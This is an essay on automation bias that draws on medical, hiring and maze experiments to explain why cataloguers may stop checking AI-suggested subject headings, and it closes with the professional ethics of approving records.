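Labelling doctors' notes is the medical task most like subject cataloguing. An annotator finds each phrase that refers to a medical concept, then matches it to one of more than 400,000 terms in a vocabulary. For "carbo", for instance, the annotator has to recognise the cancer drug carboplatin and find its entry. A cataloguer using LCSH would be familiar with both the two-step judgement and the size of the vocabulary.

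*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studied 18 people doing this work. The paper calls them clinicians, but 14 were still medical students. The software is older than today's language models, so its error rates are of historical interest. The participants' behaviour is more useful because the researchers tested both an advisory list and pre-filled labels.

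In the first stage, participants highlighted phrases and chose a label for each. For some participants, the software listed ten possible labels after they highlighted a phrase. Five participants had no list, six had the standard list, and seven had a list from which the researchers had removed the right label in a quarter of the less obvious cases. Everyone could search the full vocabulary. The lists cut the median time for choosing a label from six seconds to three.

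The participants were fairly good at recognising when the list had failed. In cases that the standard software could not handle, they searched the vocabulary more than 80% of the time. They did worse where the software would normally have succeeded but the researchers had removed the right label. In those cases they searched 73% of the time and found the right phrase and label in only 53% of cases, against 76% for the other two groups. Some accepted a label that was close but not right, such as "ultrasonography" when the note meant an echocardiogram. A cataloguer might similarly accept "Butterflies" for a book on how butterflies are named, because the list is usually right and that is the closest heading on it.

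In the second stage, some notes came with phrases already marked and labelled. Participants accepted more than 99% of the correct annotations. The median participant also accepted 17% of the wrong labels unchanged, though one accepted 8% and another 58%. Ten participants accepted the label "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough. None of them opened the definition, which was one click away.

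The researchers also gave one group labels on phrases that should have had none, such as "sister". On average, these participants kept a third of these labels. Nobody in the other groups labelled the same phrases.

The effect on omission errors was more worrying. Participants with pre-filled labels marked a median of 58% of the phrases that the software had left blank, while those without them marked 74%. The gap was wider for compound terms, at 31% against 64%. Levy and colleagues also compared each participant's results between stages. The share of these harder phrases that participants found fell by an average of 12% among those who received pre-filled labels and rose by 4% among those who did not.

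None of them noticed. In the exit survey, all the participants with pre-filled labels said the labels had made the rest of the note easier to deal with. One said they had "made sure to double check" for gaps, but their coverage of the harder phrases had dropped from 63% to 37%.

Even so, participants with pre-filled labels found slightly more of the right annotations overall. People working without them missed some common terms that the software had marked for the other group, so pre-filling reduced omissions of easy terms but made people more likely to miss harder ones. A similar cataloguing tool could raise the average number of useful headings per record and still make cataloguers more likely to miss a book's less obvious subjects.

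The experiment does not allow a clean comparison of the two displays, because everyone worked with or without lists first and then did the pre-filled stage on different notes. Only three people did the second stage without pre-filled labels. Wrong labels had no consequences for patients, and Levy and colleagues acknowledge that people might take more care when something depended on the result. Comparing people with their own earlier performance gives stronger evidence than comparing such small groups, and both comparisons support the same conclusion.

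### When experts receive wrong advice

Medical researchers can give experts a wrong suggestion and see whether the experts follow it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The system's first ten suggestions were right, but the researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

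| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did almost equally well with right suggestions, and all three did far worse with wrong ones. Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% with right suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. That gap includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it doesn't show how far wrong suggestions lowered the radiologists' unaided accuracy.

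*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Right suggestions helped the participants considerably, while wrong ones pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline without AI help.

Rosbach and colleagues found a much smaller number in their pathology experiment, which compared experts' estimates of tumour-cell percentages with and without AI. The 28 experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, each assessed 20 images. The AI, a working program, was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum needed for a common DNA test.

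In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert switched from their first answer to the AI's side of that line. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in 38. Rosbach and colleagues divide 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%, and note that an older review of medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%.

This 7% is not comparable with the percentages for mammograms, because it is a share of all 560 assessments. These include cases in which the AI was right or the expert's first answer was already wrong, where automation bias could not be counted. If, for example, the expert was right at first and the AI's advice was wrong in only 140 cases, the same 38 errors would be 27% of the cases in which such an error was possible. A manager who reads that experts follow wrong advice "7% of the time" should check which cases the percentage is based on.

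Some of the 38 changes may also have had little to do with the AI. A pathologist's estimate can cross the threshold through ordinary variation, for example by going from 24% to 26% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without the AI to show how often this happens. In the statistical analysis, which gives better evidence of the AI's influence, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own first figure a weight of 0.55 across all the assisted estimates.

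The AI still helped on average. It reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 for the half of the images they had only ten seconds to assess. Wrong advice overturned 19 right answers both with and without time pressure, but the mean error in those cases was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. With so few cases, the difference could easily be smaller or larger in another group of pathologists.

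Radiologists can also miss something because AI did not flag it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately filled the set with AI errors. Still, the readers were qualified and were examining the kind of image they read for a living, and the missing prompts seem to have made them overlook cancers they would otherwise have found.

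There is less evidence on written advice from language models. Sánchez reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians, who worked through six written cases and could consult a model if they wished. One group received the model's normal suggestions. For the other group, the researchers added serious errors to the suggestions in three of the cases, and this group reasoned less accurately as a result. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

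Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. In another randomised trial in Sánchez's review, 50 physicians worked on difficult cases using ordinary reference materials, either alone or with GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Their median scores were 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that physicians may have dismissed right answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test this. Cataloguers can also reject good headings, and a library that checks only for wrongly accepted headings would miss these errors.

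### How much experience helps

When the AI system's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists reading mammograms were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. Dratsch and colleagues also measured how far readers followed the system when it wrongly suggested a more suspicious category. The average bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the most experienced.

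Long experience made radiologists less likely to give the wrong rating when the suggestion was wrong, but the most experienced group still did so more than half the time. That group averaged more than 15 years in the field, according to Inside Precision Medicine, a medical news site.

Experience had a similar but weaker effect among the pathologists. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on the AI on a scale from 0 to 1 and sorted the experts into four bands, from under five years' experience to over 15. Each step up was associated with a drop of 0.06 in reliance, so the model predicts a difference of 0.18 between the lowest and highest bands, though only two people were in the lowest. Experts who were more confident when working alone also relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident with the AI in view relied on it more. A reviewer's confidence in a finished record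 is therefore a poor guide to how well they checked it.

Skill may matter less than experience. Levy and colleagues found no clear relationship between how well people labelled notes in the first stage and how many wrong pre-filled labels they accepted in the second. The person who accepted 58% of the wrong labels had been more accurate than average for their group, and the one who accepted 8% had found fewer correct annotations than average. But the group was small and mostly students, so a relationship might well appear in a wider range of people.

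In cataloguing, it also isn't obvious which kind of experience should count. A senior radiologist has usually spent years looking at the same kind of image, but a senior cataloguer may have worked with LCSH for 20 years and know nothing about the subject of the next book. That cataloguer might be little better than a new colleague at noticing a heading that doesn't fit. The safest inference from the medical evidence is that a library should not exempt senior staff from any new checks.

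### Do experts behave differently in their own work?

In most of these experiments, people made decisions that had no consequences. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this may explain much of the automation bias researchers find. They reviewed user studies of AI assistance and compared those that found the bias with those that did not.

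Five of the studies that found automation bias used crowdworkers, who judged questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend and had no stake in the answer. Two more used people with relevant expertise, but on tasks that weren't part of their work. Three gave experts tasks that matched their real work and found much weaker evidence of bias. In the four studies that found little or no bias, all the participants were experts doing tasks that suited their jobs. One of those four looked at decisions people made when an algorithm's scores were wrong, so good advice can't explain the whole pattern.

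A crowdworker earns more by finishing quickly, while a cataloguer may have to work with the same record for years. This difference is a serious objection to applying laboratory percentages to libraries. The Schroeder experiment in particular provides little evidence about how often a conscientious professional would accept a bad label.

The review is weaker evidence that professionals are safe from automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche say that nine studies found the bias but sort ten into their groups, which matters a little when the comparison includes so few. More importantly, the studies differed in many ways besides their participants. Most of those that found the bias asked people to predict an uncertain future, which Ziadeh and Knoche acknowledge makes people more dependent on AI. No experiment in their comparison gave the same experts the same advice in both a real and an artificial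 task.

They also count the Levy experiment among those with mismatched tasks, describing it as labelling medical articles by topic. The participants in fact labelled concepts in patients' notes, but the objection is still reasonable, because medical students don't normally do this. Cataloguers, however, routinely choose terms from a very large vocabulary, so for them the problem with the experiment is its participants rather than its task.

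The mammogram experiment is harder to reconcile with the review, which does not include it. Reading mammograms is familiar work for radiologists, yet even the most experienced made many errors after wrong suggestions. The pathologists were also making a familiar kind of estimate, and they showed a smaller effect. Familiarity with the work is evidently not enough to protect experts. Real consequences might protect them better, but neither experiment tested this, since no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

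Studies of actual patients have produced mixed results. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to ordinary breast screening or screening with AI support. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Readers in both groups correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. This is strong evidence that experts can work well with a good tool, from far more cases than any of the experiments on wrong advice. But the trial measured the combined performance of readers and AI, and did not separately measure what readers did when the AI was wrong.

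A study in Poland followed 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, before and after their hospitals introduced AI assistance. Sánchez reports that in examinations without the AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The AI may not have caused the drop, because the patients or the workload may also have changed. If it did, lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors were examining real patients.

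### What carries over to cataloguing

Sánchez objects that the mammogram experiment gave wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases (30%), far more often than systems in clinical use. Many published error rates for subject headings are higher than that. The Library of Congress reported accuracy below 50% for subjects, and indexers left out most of what MTI suggested in 2002. At least with tools like these, cataloguers see wrong suggestions often enough for the medical experiments to be relevant.

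They wouldn't necessarily follow wrong suggestions as often as the radiologists did. The radiologists had reason to trust the system because its first ten answers were right. The indexers in 2002 saw poor suggestions on almost every article and were wary. A tool that is right nine times out of ten might therefore make fewer errors in total, but users might be more likely to accept each one. The experiments in cataloguing and indexing described here don't test this.

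The medical percentages also depend on each case having one right answer. A tumour estimate is on one side of 25% or the other, but a book can have several defensible sets of headings. Counting every switch between defensible headings as automation bias would exaggerate the harm, but ignoring them all would miss a gradual loss of variety as libraries that once described a book differently came to use the same few headings.

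Cataloguers may find AI suggestions harder to check than the radiologists and pathologists in these experiments did, because the image was next to the suggestion, while a cataloguer has to open the book. *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so the medical results may understate the risk for cataloguers.

The findings on omissions probably apply best to cataloguing, because they depend less on medicine. The people labelling notes had to decide when they had found everything, just as a cataloguer must decide when a record has enough headings. They and the breast-screening readers both missed more of what the machine had left out. To detect this, a library would need to test whether its staff still find subjects that the suggestions omit, as well as whether they reject wrong suggestions.

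Human advice carries this risk too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A library that compares AI suggestions with records copied from other libraries may therefore find similar numbers of poor headings in both, because its cataloguers started from an existing answer each time. To learn how either starting point affects their judgement, the library would also need some records that cataloguers made from the book alone.

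## Why professionals stop checking

A cataloguer needs about as long to check a good heading as a poor one, so as a tool improves, the cataloguer spends more time confirming good headings for each poor one found. This is probably the simplest reason conscientious people check less, but attention, judgement and working conditions also matter.

Researchers have tested some of these causes much more thoroughly than others, and mostly outside libraries. Each cause should leave signs that a manager could look for. The signs suggested below follow from how the causes work, and nobody appears to have tested them on cataloguers.

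### The cost of finding an error

Suppose a check takes 4 minutes and always reveals whether a heading is poor. The cost of finding one error is then:

minutes per error found = minutes per check ÷ share of suggestions that are wrong

| Suggestions that are wrong | Checks per error found | Minutes per error found |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 20% | 5 | 20 |
| 5% | 20 | 80 |
| 1% | 100 | 400 |

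If a tool is wrong 5% of the time and each check takes 4 minutes, a cataloguer spends about 80 minutes checking for every poor heading the tool suggests. Checking is worthwhile only if a poor heading does more harm than the loss of that time, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it does. A slightly broad heading on a book that few people want may do very little harm, while a wrong one in a record that hundreds of libraries copy could do a lot. The harm also falls on readers who fail to find the book, rather than on the cataloguer who spends time checking.

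In practice, reviewers miss some errors, which increases the checking time per error found. If a reviewer notices only half of the poor headings at an error rate of 5%, that time rises to 160 minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of human review of AI output, points out that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, so the time per error found may rise for this reason too when the output is very accurate.

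Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how a rational person can end up accepting advice that is worse than their own judgement. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works the problem out alone, and accepts when:

chance the AI is right ≥ chance the person is right − effort ÷ (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

Suppose a cataloguer working from the book chooses the right heading 80% of the time and the tool does so 70% of the time. If the effort of working from the book counts as 2, and the reward for a right heading and the penalty for a wrong one add up to 10, the cataloguer accepts the tool's heading whenever the tool's accuracy is above 0.80 − 2/10, or 0.60. The tool's accuracy is 0.70, so the cataloguer accepts a heading that is more likely to be wrong than their own would be. If the reward and penalty add up to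 40, the threshold rises to 0.75 and the cataloguer does the work.

Holstein and colleagues tested this idea with 180 people recruited online, who had five minutes to identify up to 30 distorted images. Those paid 6p for each right answer accepted the AI's label outright about half the time. When half of that money became a bonus for solving an image independently, people accepted the label outright only 13% of the time. Their reliance on the AI fell by less than this suggests, because many chose to "solve" the image and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. The researchers also tried a bonus that applied only when the AI was unsure. On images that people usually identified better than the AI, this raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%, so people could have avoided some of the earlier mistakes with more effort.

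The effort of checking also affects whether people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) report five experiments in which 731 crowdworkers had to choose the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested the correct exit 80% of the time. People accepted its wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, where they could easily trace the route themselves.

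In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the AI's route was highlighted, because they could see where it went through a wall. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") was harder to follow and did not help in this way. In a follow-up with 15 participants, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, the same people accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

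These results fit the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. They don't show that better suggestions make people check less, because the AI was equally accurate throughout. The maze was also in plain view, whereas a cataloguer has to open a book to see what is inside.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, whose real test results he had. He randomly gave some recruiters an AI that was right about 85% of the time and others one that was right about 75% of the time, and told them these figures. The recruiters with the more accurate AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application.

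It is less clear whether recruiters with the better AI also made worse decisions. They did significantly worse on a score that took their confidence into account, but not on the plain count of right and wrong decisions. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) estimates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right 74.4% of the time with the better AI, 75.4% with the weaker one and 72.3% with none. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two tools differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters with the better AI read that it had made "a few mistakes", while those with the weaker one read "some mistakes", which may have affected how hard they worked. The evidence that people put less effort into checking a better tool is therefore stronger than the evidence that their final decisions get worse.

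Economists have reached a similar conclusion in theory. Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder* summarises an analysis by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI's errors become rarer. If a tool is right half the time, a reviewer who approves everything gets half the answers wrong. If it is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer gets only 1% wrong, so perfect checking would raise accuracy by just one percentage point. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that any scheme that pays people only for accuracy has this problem. A cataloguer on a fixed salary has no accuracy bonus to lose, but may still feel that a morning of checking that found no errors was wasted.

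If reviewers skip checks mainly because of the time and effort involved, they will accept suggestions more often where checks take longest, even if those suggestions are no better. A manager could test this by comparing acceptance rates for long subdivided headings and single terms, or for printed books kept in another building and ebooks that open on the same screen.

### Attention after a run of good suggestions

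A reviewer can also stop checking without deciding to. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explain that people with several tasks have to divide their attention between the machine's output and the work they do by hand. While the output is right, checking it less does no harm, so their attention gradually moves to the work that seems to need it more. When an error appears, they may not look at it, or may look without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey report that this happens to experts as well as novices, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

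A cataloguer has to divide their attention among the many fields in a record. The name of an obscure editor may need a long search, while five suggested subject headings look finished. After 30 books with good suggestions, the cataloguer may spend their time on the thirty-first searching for the editor and barely glance at the heading "Television broadcasting--Soviet Union".

The theory is based largely on work such as flying, where people have to watch several instruments at once. It fits cataloguing imperfectly, because a cataloguer can finish one field before starting the next. But Rosbach and colleagues' review of earlier research notes that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task. The difficulty of checking may cause the bias even without competing tasks, which would bring the explanation back to the effort involved.

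The kinds of error that reviewers miss can help to show whether the cause is the effort of checking or a lapse in attention. Effort can explain why someone didn't read the introduction to find out whether a book covers Soviet television. It doesn't explain well why someone missed "Myanmar" in a heading where any cataloguer who uses LCSH regularly would expect "Burma". If reviewers miss errors like that after long runs of good suggestions, and catch more of them just after a colleague has found one, a lapse in attention is the more likely cause.

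Professionals who work faster have not necessarily stopped checking. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study spent less time on each application in the second half of the task, whichever AI they had, but their accuracy hardly changed, so they may have learned where to look.

### Losing practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower effect in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial processes. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade because the operator no longer practises them. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more training after a process is automated than they did before.

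Cataloguers become fluent in LCSH partly by building hundreds of headings for ordinary books. A tool that handles most of those books well and leaves cataloguers the difficult ones would reduce that practice. After two years of mostly approving its headings, a cataloguer might still sense that "Television broadcasting--History--20th century--Europe, Eastern" is in the wrong order but need ten minutes with the manual to correct it. Rejecting a heading then takes longer, which makes it more tempting to accept the next one. New staff who start with the tool may never become fluent.

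This is a plausible account of cataloguing, but there is little direct evidence for it. The closest case among professionals is from Poland, where endoscopists working without AI found fewer growths after their hospitals introduced it than before. Other changes at the hospitals could explain the drop.

A library might first notice that its cataloguers are out of practice when the AI tool is unavailable and records take longer than they did before the tool was introduced. Another sign would be reviewers rejecting a poor heading without replacing it, because recognising an error takes less skill than building the right heading.

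### How the suggestion affects judgement

A reviewer who pays attention and has time to check can still reach a worse answer because of an AI suggestion. The best-tested cause is anchoring. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who first described it, found that even an irrelevant number pulled people's later estimates towards that number.

Moving towards a machine's advice can be sensible, but the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment did so even when the AI's figure was inaccurate. They moved less in those cases, so they seem to have partly recognised the poor advice, but they did not manage to disregard it.

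Nobody appears to have measured anchoring on subject headings, although one of the MEDLINE indexers described considering terms they would normally have left out. A manager could check for it by looking at the headings that reviewers substitute for rejected suggestions. If nearly all of them begin with the same word as the suggestion, and cataloguers who start from the book choose more varied ones, the suggestion has probably narrowed the reviewers' search.

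Cataloguers can also stop searching once they see a plausible heading. Vasconcelos and colleagues draw on the idea that people are "satisficers", who look for an answer that is good enough and then stop. This could be why some of the people labelling medical notes settled for a label that was close but not right. In a catalogue, the same habit would produce many headings that are slightly too broad and few that are absurd.

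People may also be less critical of a suggestion that fits what they already believe. In *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024), 260 people chose job applicants using an algorithm's scores, which were racially biased for some participants. When asked directly, about 60% of this group had not noticed the bias, and people with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were more likely to miss it. Yet people changed the biased scores more often than the unbiased ones, so some may have corrected individual scores without seeing the pattern.

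A cataloguer who already thinks of Indigenous land claims as a form of nationalism might similarly see nothing wrong with "Self-determination, National" for *Possessed Landscapes*. This is only an inference from the hiring experiment. The cataloguer would find the mistake hard to detect alone because the suggestion would match their own judgement.

### Trust, confidence and confident wording

Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 study by John Lee and Neville Moray, who found that people are more likely to go along with automation when they trust it more than their own judgement. A cataloguer who is more confident about Renaissance art than polymer chemistry might therefore overrule a tool on art and defer to it on chemistry, even if they trust the tool equally on both.

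Self-confidence does not always protect professionals. Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters did better than the less experienced ones when they had the weaker AI. But among recruiters who received perfect recommendations, the experienced ones did worse because they overruled correct advice. Working with AI can also raise confidence. The pathologists' average confidence was 3.30 out of 5 alone and 3.64 with the AI. Some of this increase was justified, because their estimates were also better on average.

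If a reviewer accepts many more suggestions in unfamiliar subjects than in familiar ones, and the suggestions are equally good in both, low self-confidence is a likely reason. Suggestions in unfamiliar subjects may also be harder for the reviewer to check.

There is less evidence that fluent or confident wording makes people accept errors. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, asked GPT-3.5, an early language model, for a treatment plan for a form of meningitis. It produced a detailed, well-organised plan with two dangerous recommendations. The newer GPT-4 approved the plan when asked to assess it. They argue that the authoritative style makes such errors easy for non-specialists to overlook. This is a reasonable warning from infectious disease specialists, but they did not test whether readers accept the same error more often when it is worded confidently rather than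 hesitantly.

In the maze experiments, people who received written directions accepted wrong exits about as often as people who received no explanation, which is some evidence against the idea that any explanation increases trust. But the directions were a list of turns, not persuasive prose, and *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people respond to false AI answers, suggests that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

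A heading such as "Butterflies" can't be worded more or less confidently, so confident wording probably matters mainly when a tool explains its choices. Reviewers may be influenced by that wording if they defend a heading by repeating the tool's explanation and can't point to anything in the book that supports it.

### Time pressure, quotas and backlogs

Studies conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which it increased reliance and another in which it reduced reliance. In their own experiment, a ten-second limit raised pathologists' average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it did not increase the number of correct answers they abandoned after wrong advice.

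The conflict may arise because people in a hurry do whatever is quickest, which depends on the task. A rushed cataloguer who has to open a separate window to see suggestions may not bother. If the suggested headings are already in the record, leaving them is quicker than changing them. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation in cataloguing.

Rosbach and colleagues also note that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown on each one. The same is true of a cataloguer with a monthly quota, who can spend 20 minutes checking one book but then has less time for the others. Removing errors also does not count towards a quota that measures only finished records. Holstein and colleagues name large caseloads as a likely cause of excessive reliance in medicine, law and content moderation, but their experiment did not test this, since all participants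 had the same time limit.

A growing workload can also cancel out the benefit of a better tool. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals still rise by half. Similarly, if a library that made 1,000 records a month with poor headings in 10% of them now makes 3,000 with poor headings in 5%, it produces 150 poor records a month instead of 100.

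Pressure is a likely cause if cataloguers accept a larger share of AI suggestions at the end of the month or as a backlog grows, then a smaller share when the work eases. The manager would first have to rule out a change in the material, because libraries sometimes clear a backlog by cataloguing the easy books together.

### Unfamiliar subjects and languages

An unfamiliar subject makes each check slower and less reliable. In a small study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), about 86% of 22 people said they could verify AI answers to simple problems, and 68% said they could for difficult ones. These are self-assessments, so they don't show how many people could have found an error.

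A cataloguer who can't read a book's language can't tell from the table of contents what the book is about. A machine translation would help, but if the same model produced both the translation and the suggested headings, one misunderstanding could affect both. Their agreement would then make the cataloguer more confident in the mistake.

Poor headings should then cluster in particular languages or subjects, even in the work of reviewers who are careful elsewhere. A manager who looks only at each person's overall error rate could mistake a poor match between books and staff for a lack of effort.

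### Expecting someone else to catch the error

A reviewer may also check less because a colleague will look at the record later. This can be sensible, given how long checking takes. Suppose the tool is wrong 5% of the time, finding an error takes 80 minutes, and the reviewer expects a colleague to catch three-quarters of any errors that remain. Only one in four of the errors the reviewer finds would otherwise have stayed in the catalogue, so preventing each of those takes 320 minutes of checking.

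The colleague can reason the same way and look less carefully at a record that someone has already reviewed. Even if both act honestly, the record may get less scrutiny than one careful person would have given it. Shared catalogues spread this problem across libraries. A cataloguer can assume that another member will correct a WorldCat record, while that member copies it, assuming the first library checked it.

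It seems very plausible that cataloguers check suggestions less when they expect a second reviewer, but there appears to be no experiment on this. If they do, first reviewers will let more errors through after a library introduces a second check. A manager could also check for this by asking both reviewers which of them compares the headings with the book.

### Why carelessness is a poor explanation

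How much people check depends on their conditions as well as on how careful they are. Nineteen of Dell'Acqua's 181 recruiters failed a simple attention check, and the people labelling medical notes differed greatly in how many wrong labels they accepted. But carelessness doesn't explain why the same maze participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward rose. Dell'Acqua also assigned the recruiters at random, so there is no reason to think that the less diligent ones all received the better AI.

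A manager who blames carelessness may remind staff to be more careful, or replace the person who missed an error. Neither response makes checking quicker or reduces the quota, so the next reviewer would still spend 80 minutes checking for each error found.

It can also be reasonable not to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the error rate below which checking costs more time than it saves:

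break-even error rate = average minutes needed to find an error ÷ (minutes lost if it gets through − minutes needed to fix it now)

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and dealing with an undetected one later takes 600. The break-even rate is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. A library might estimate that a poor heading takes 4 minutes to find and 3 to fix, and does 63 minutes' worth of harm if it stays. The break-even rate would then be 4 ÷ 60, or about 6.7%.

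The model implies that, above the break-even rate, a worker who knows the tool's true error rate and checks just enough will let through the same share of errors however good the tool is. When the tool improves, the worker checks less, which cancels the gain in quality. A library could therefore buy a much better tool and get records faster, but with just as many poor headings per thousand, even if its reviewers behave rationally.

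The worker does need to know the true error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that had nine figures to check in each business brief written by another AI. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts had a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. When told the true rate, it let none through. This shows that the mechanism can work as the model predicts, but it is not evidence of how people would behave.

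To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below 0.85%, a library would need to check 352 suggestions in a row without finding an error. To be equally confident that the rate is below 6.7%, it would need to check 44. The result applies only to the kind of suggestion tested, so 44 correct headings for English novels would not justify accepting headings for chemistry theses unchecked.

Accepting suggestions without checking them is also reasonable when the reviewer can't improve on the tool. Collins points out that the recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time would have scored 85% by accepting everything, but their changes lowered their score to about 74%. A cataloguer might well be unable to improve on machine-transcribed titles, but should usually be able to improve on suggested subject headings after looking at the book.

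The hardest cases are those where nobody has measured the tool's accuracy. Lijo's model suggests that it is safer to overestimate the tool's error rate than to underestimate it. Using the example's figures, if the tool is wrong more than 8.5% of the time, a worker who underestimates the error rate tenfold loses about 34 minutes per task, including later repairs, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses about 7.

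## What professional integrity requires of the person who approves a record

When a cataloguer approves a record, colleagues and searchers assume that a competent person judged whether its headings fit the work. If nobody did, that assumption is false, even when every heading is right. A busy reviewer can have good reasons for not checking a heading, but other people don't know that the reviewer skipped it.

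Suppose a cataloguer accepts "Television and politics--Europe, Eastern" for *TV Socialism* without opening the book. The heading fits, so readers lose nothing. Another library copies the record and keeps the heading because a cataloguer approved it. That library is relying on a judgement that the cataloguer never made, and it can't tell this from the record.

A library wants the same person to finish records quickly and to give an approval that others can trust, and these aims can conflict. A machine suggestion makes a heading much quicker to accept but not much quicker to judge, because the reviewer still has to check it against the book. If the library bases its targets on how quickly headings can be accepted, the reviewer may be able to meet them only by vouching for headings they haven't judged.

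The meaning of approval is partly a convention. Cataloguers have copied one another's records for decades without opening every book. In a library where everyone knows this, approval may mean only that a record is ready to use, and no colleague there is deceived. But WorldCat combines records from libraries with very different habits, and most readers know nothing about those habits. A library that uses approval in this weaker sense should therefore tell the people who use its records.

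### Competence, honesty and care

A reviewer must be competent to judge the heading, honest about what they checked, and careful on behalf of the people who will rely on the record. A reviewer can meet some of these duties and still fail others. A cataloguer who spends an hour on a chemistry thesis without understanding it has been honest and careful, but should have passed it to someone who knows chemistry. A chemist who approves five headings without looking at the thesis is competent, but gives the false impression of having checked them.

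A reviewer needs to be careful as well as honest. They could openly mark a batch of clinical trials as unchecked, and doctors might still overlook a side effect because errors in the records made the trials hard to find. Being careful means putting more effort into records where an error would do more harm. The reviewer can check a little-used pamphlet less thoroughly, as long as they don't claim to have checked it fully.

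### What the codes require

The Cataloging Ethics Steering Committee's *Cataloguing Code of Ethics* (2021), led by cataloguers in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, commits cataloguers to "take responsibility for our cataloguing decisions" and to press for transparency in their institutions. It does not mention AI, but it makes no exception for decisions that begin with someone else's heading, so a cataloguer who accepts a suggestion is as responsible for it as for their own. Under the code, cataloguers should also work with the end user in mind, but they decide how much checking that takes.

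Medical coders turn patients' records into codes that hospitals use for billing and other purposes, and their rules are stricter about evidence. The *American Health Information Management Association Standards of Ethical Coding* (2016) allows coders to report only codes that the patient's record clearly supports, and requires them to treat coding software as a tool that can't replace their judgement. Its examples of bad practice include reporting a code "for the sake of convenience" and, with some exceptions, reusing codes from a patient's earlier visit. A similar rule for cataloguers would bar a heading that OCLC's software had copied from another book, unless the new book supported it too.

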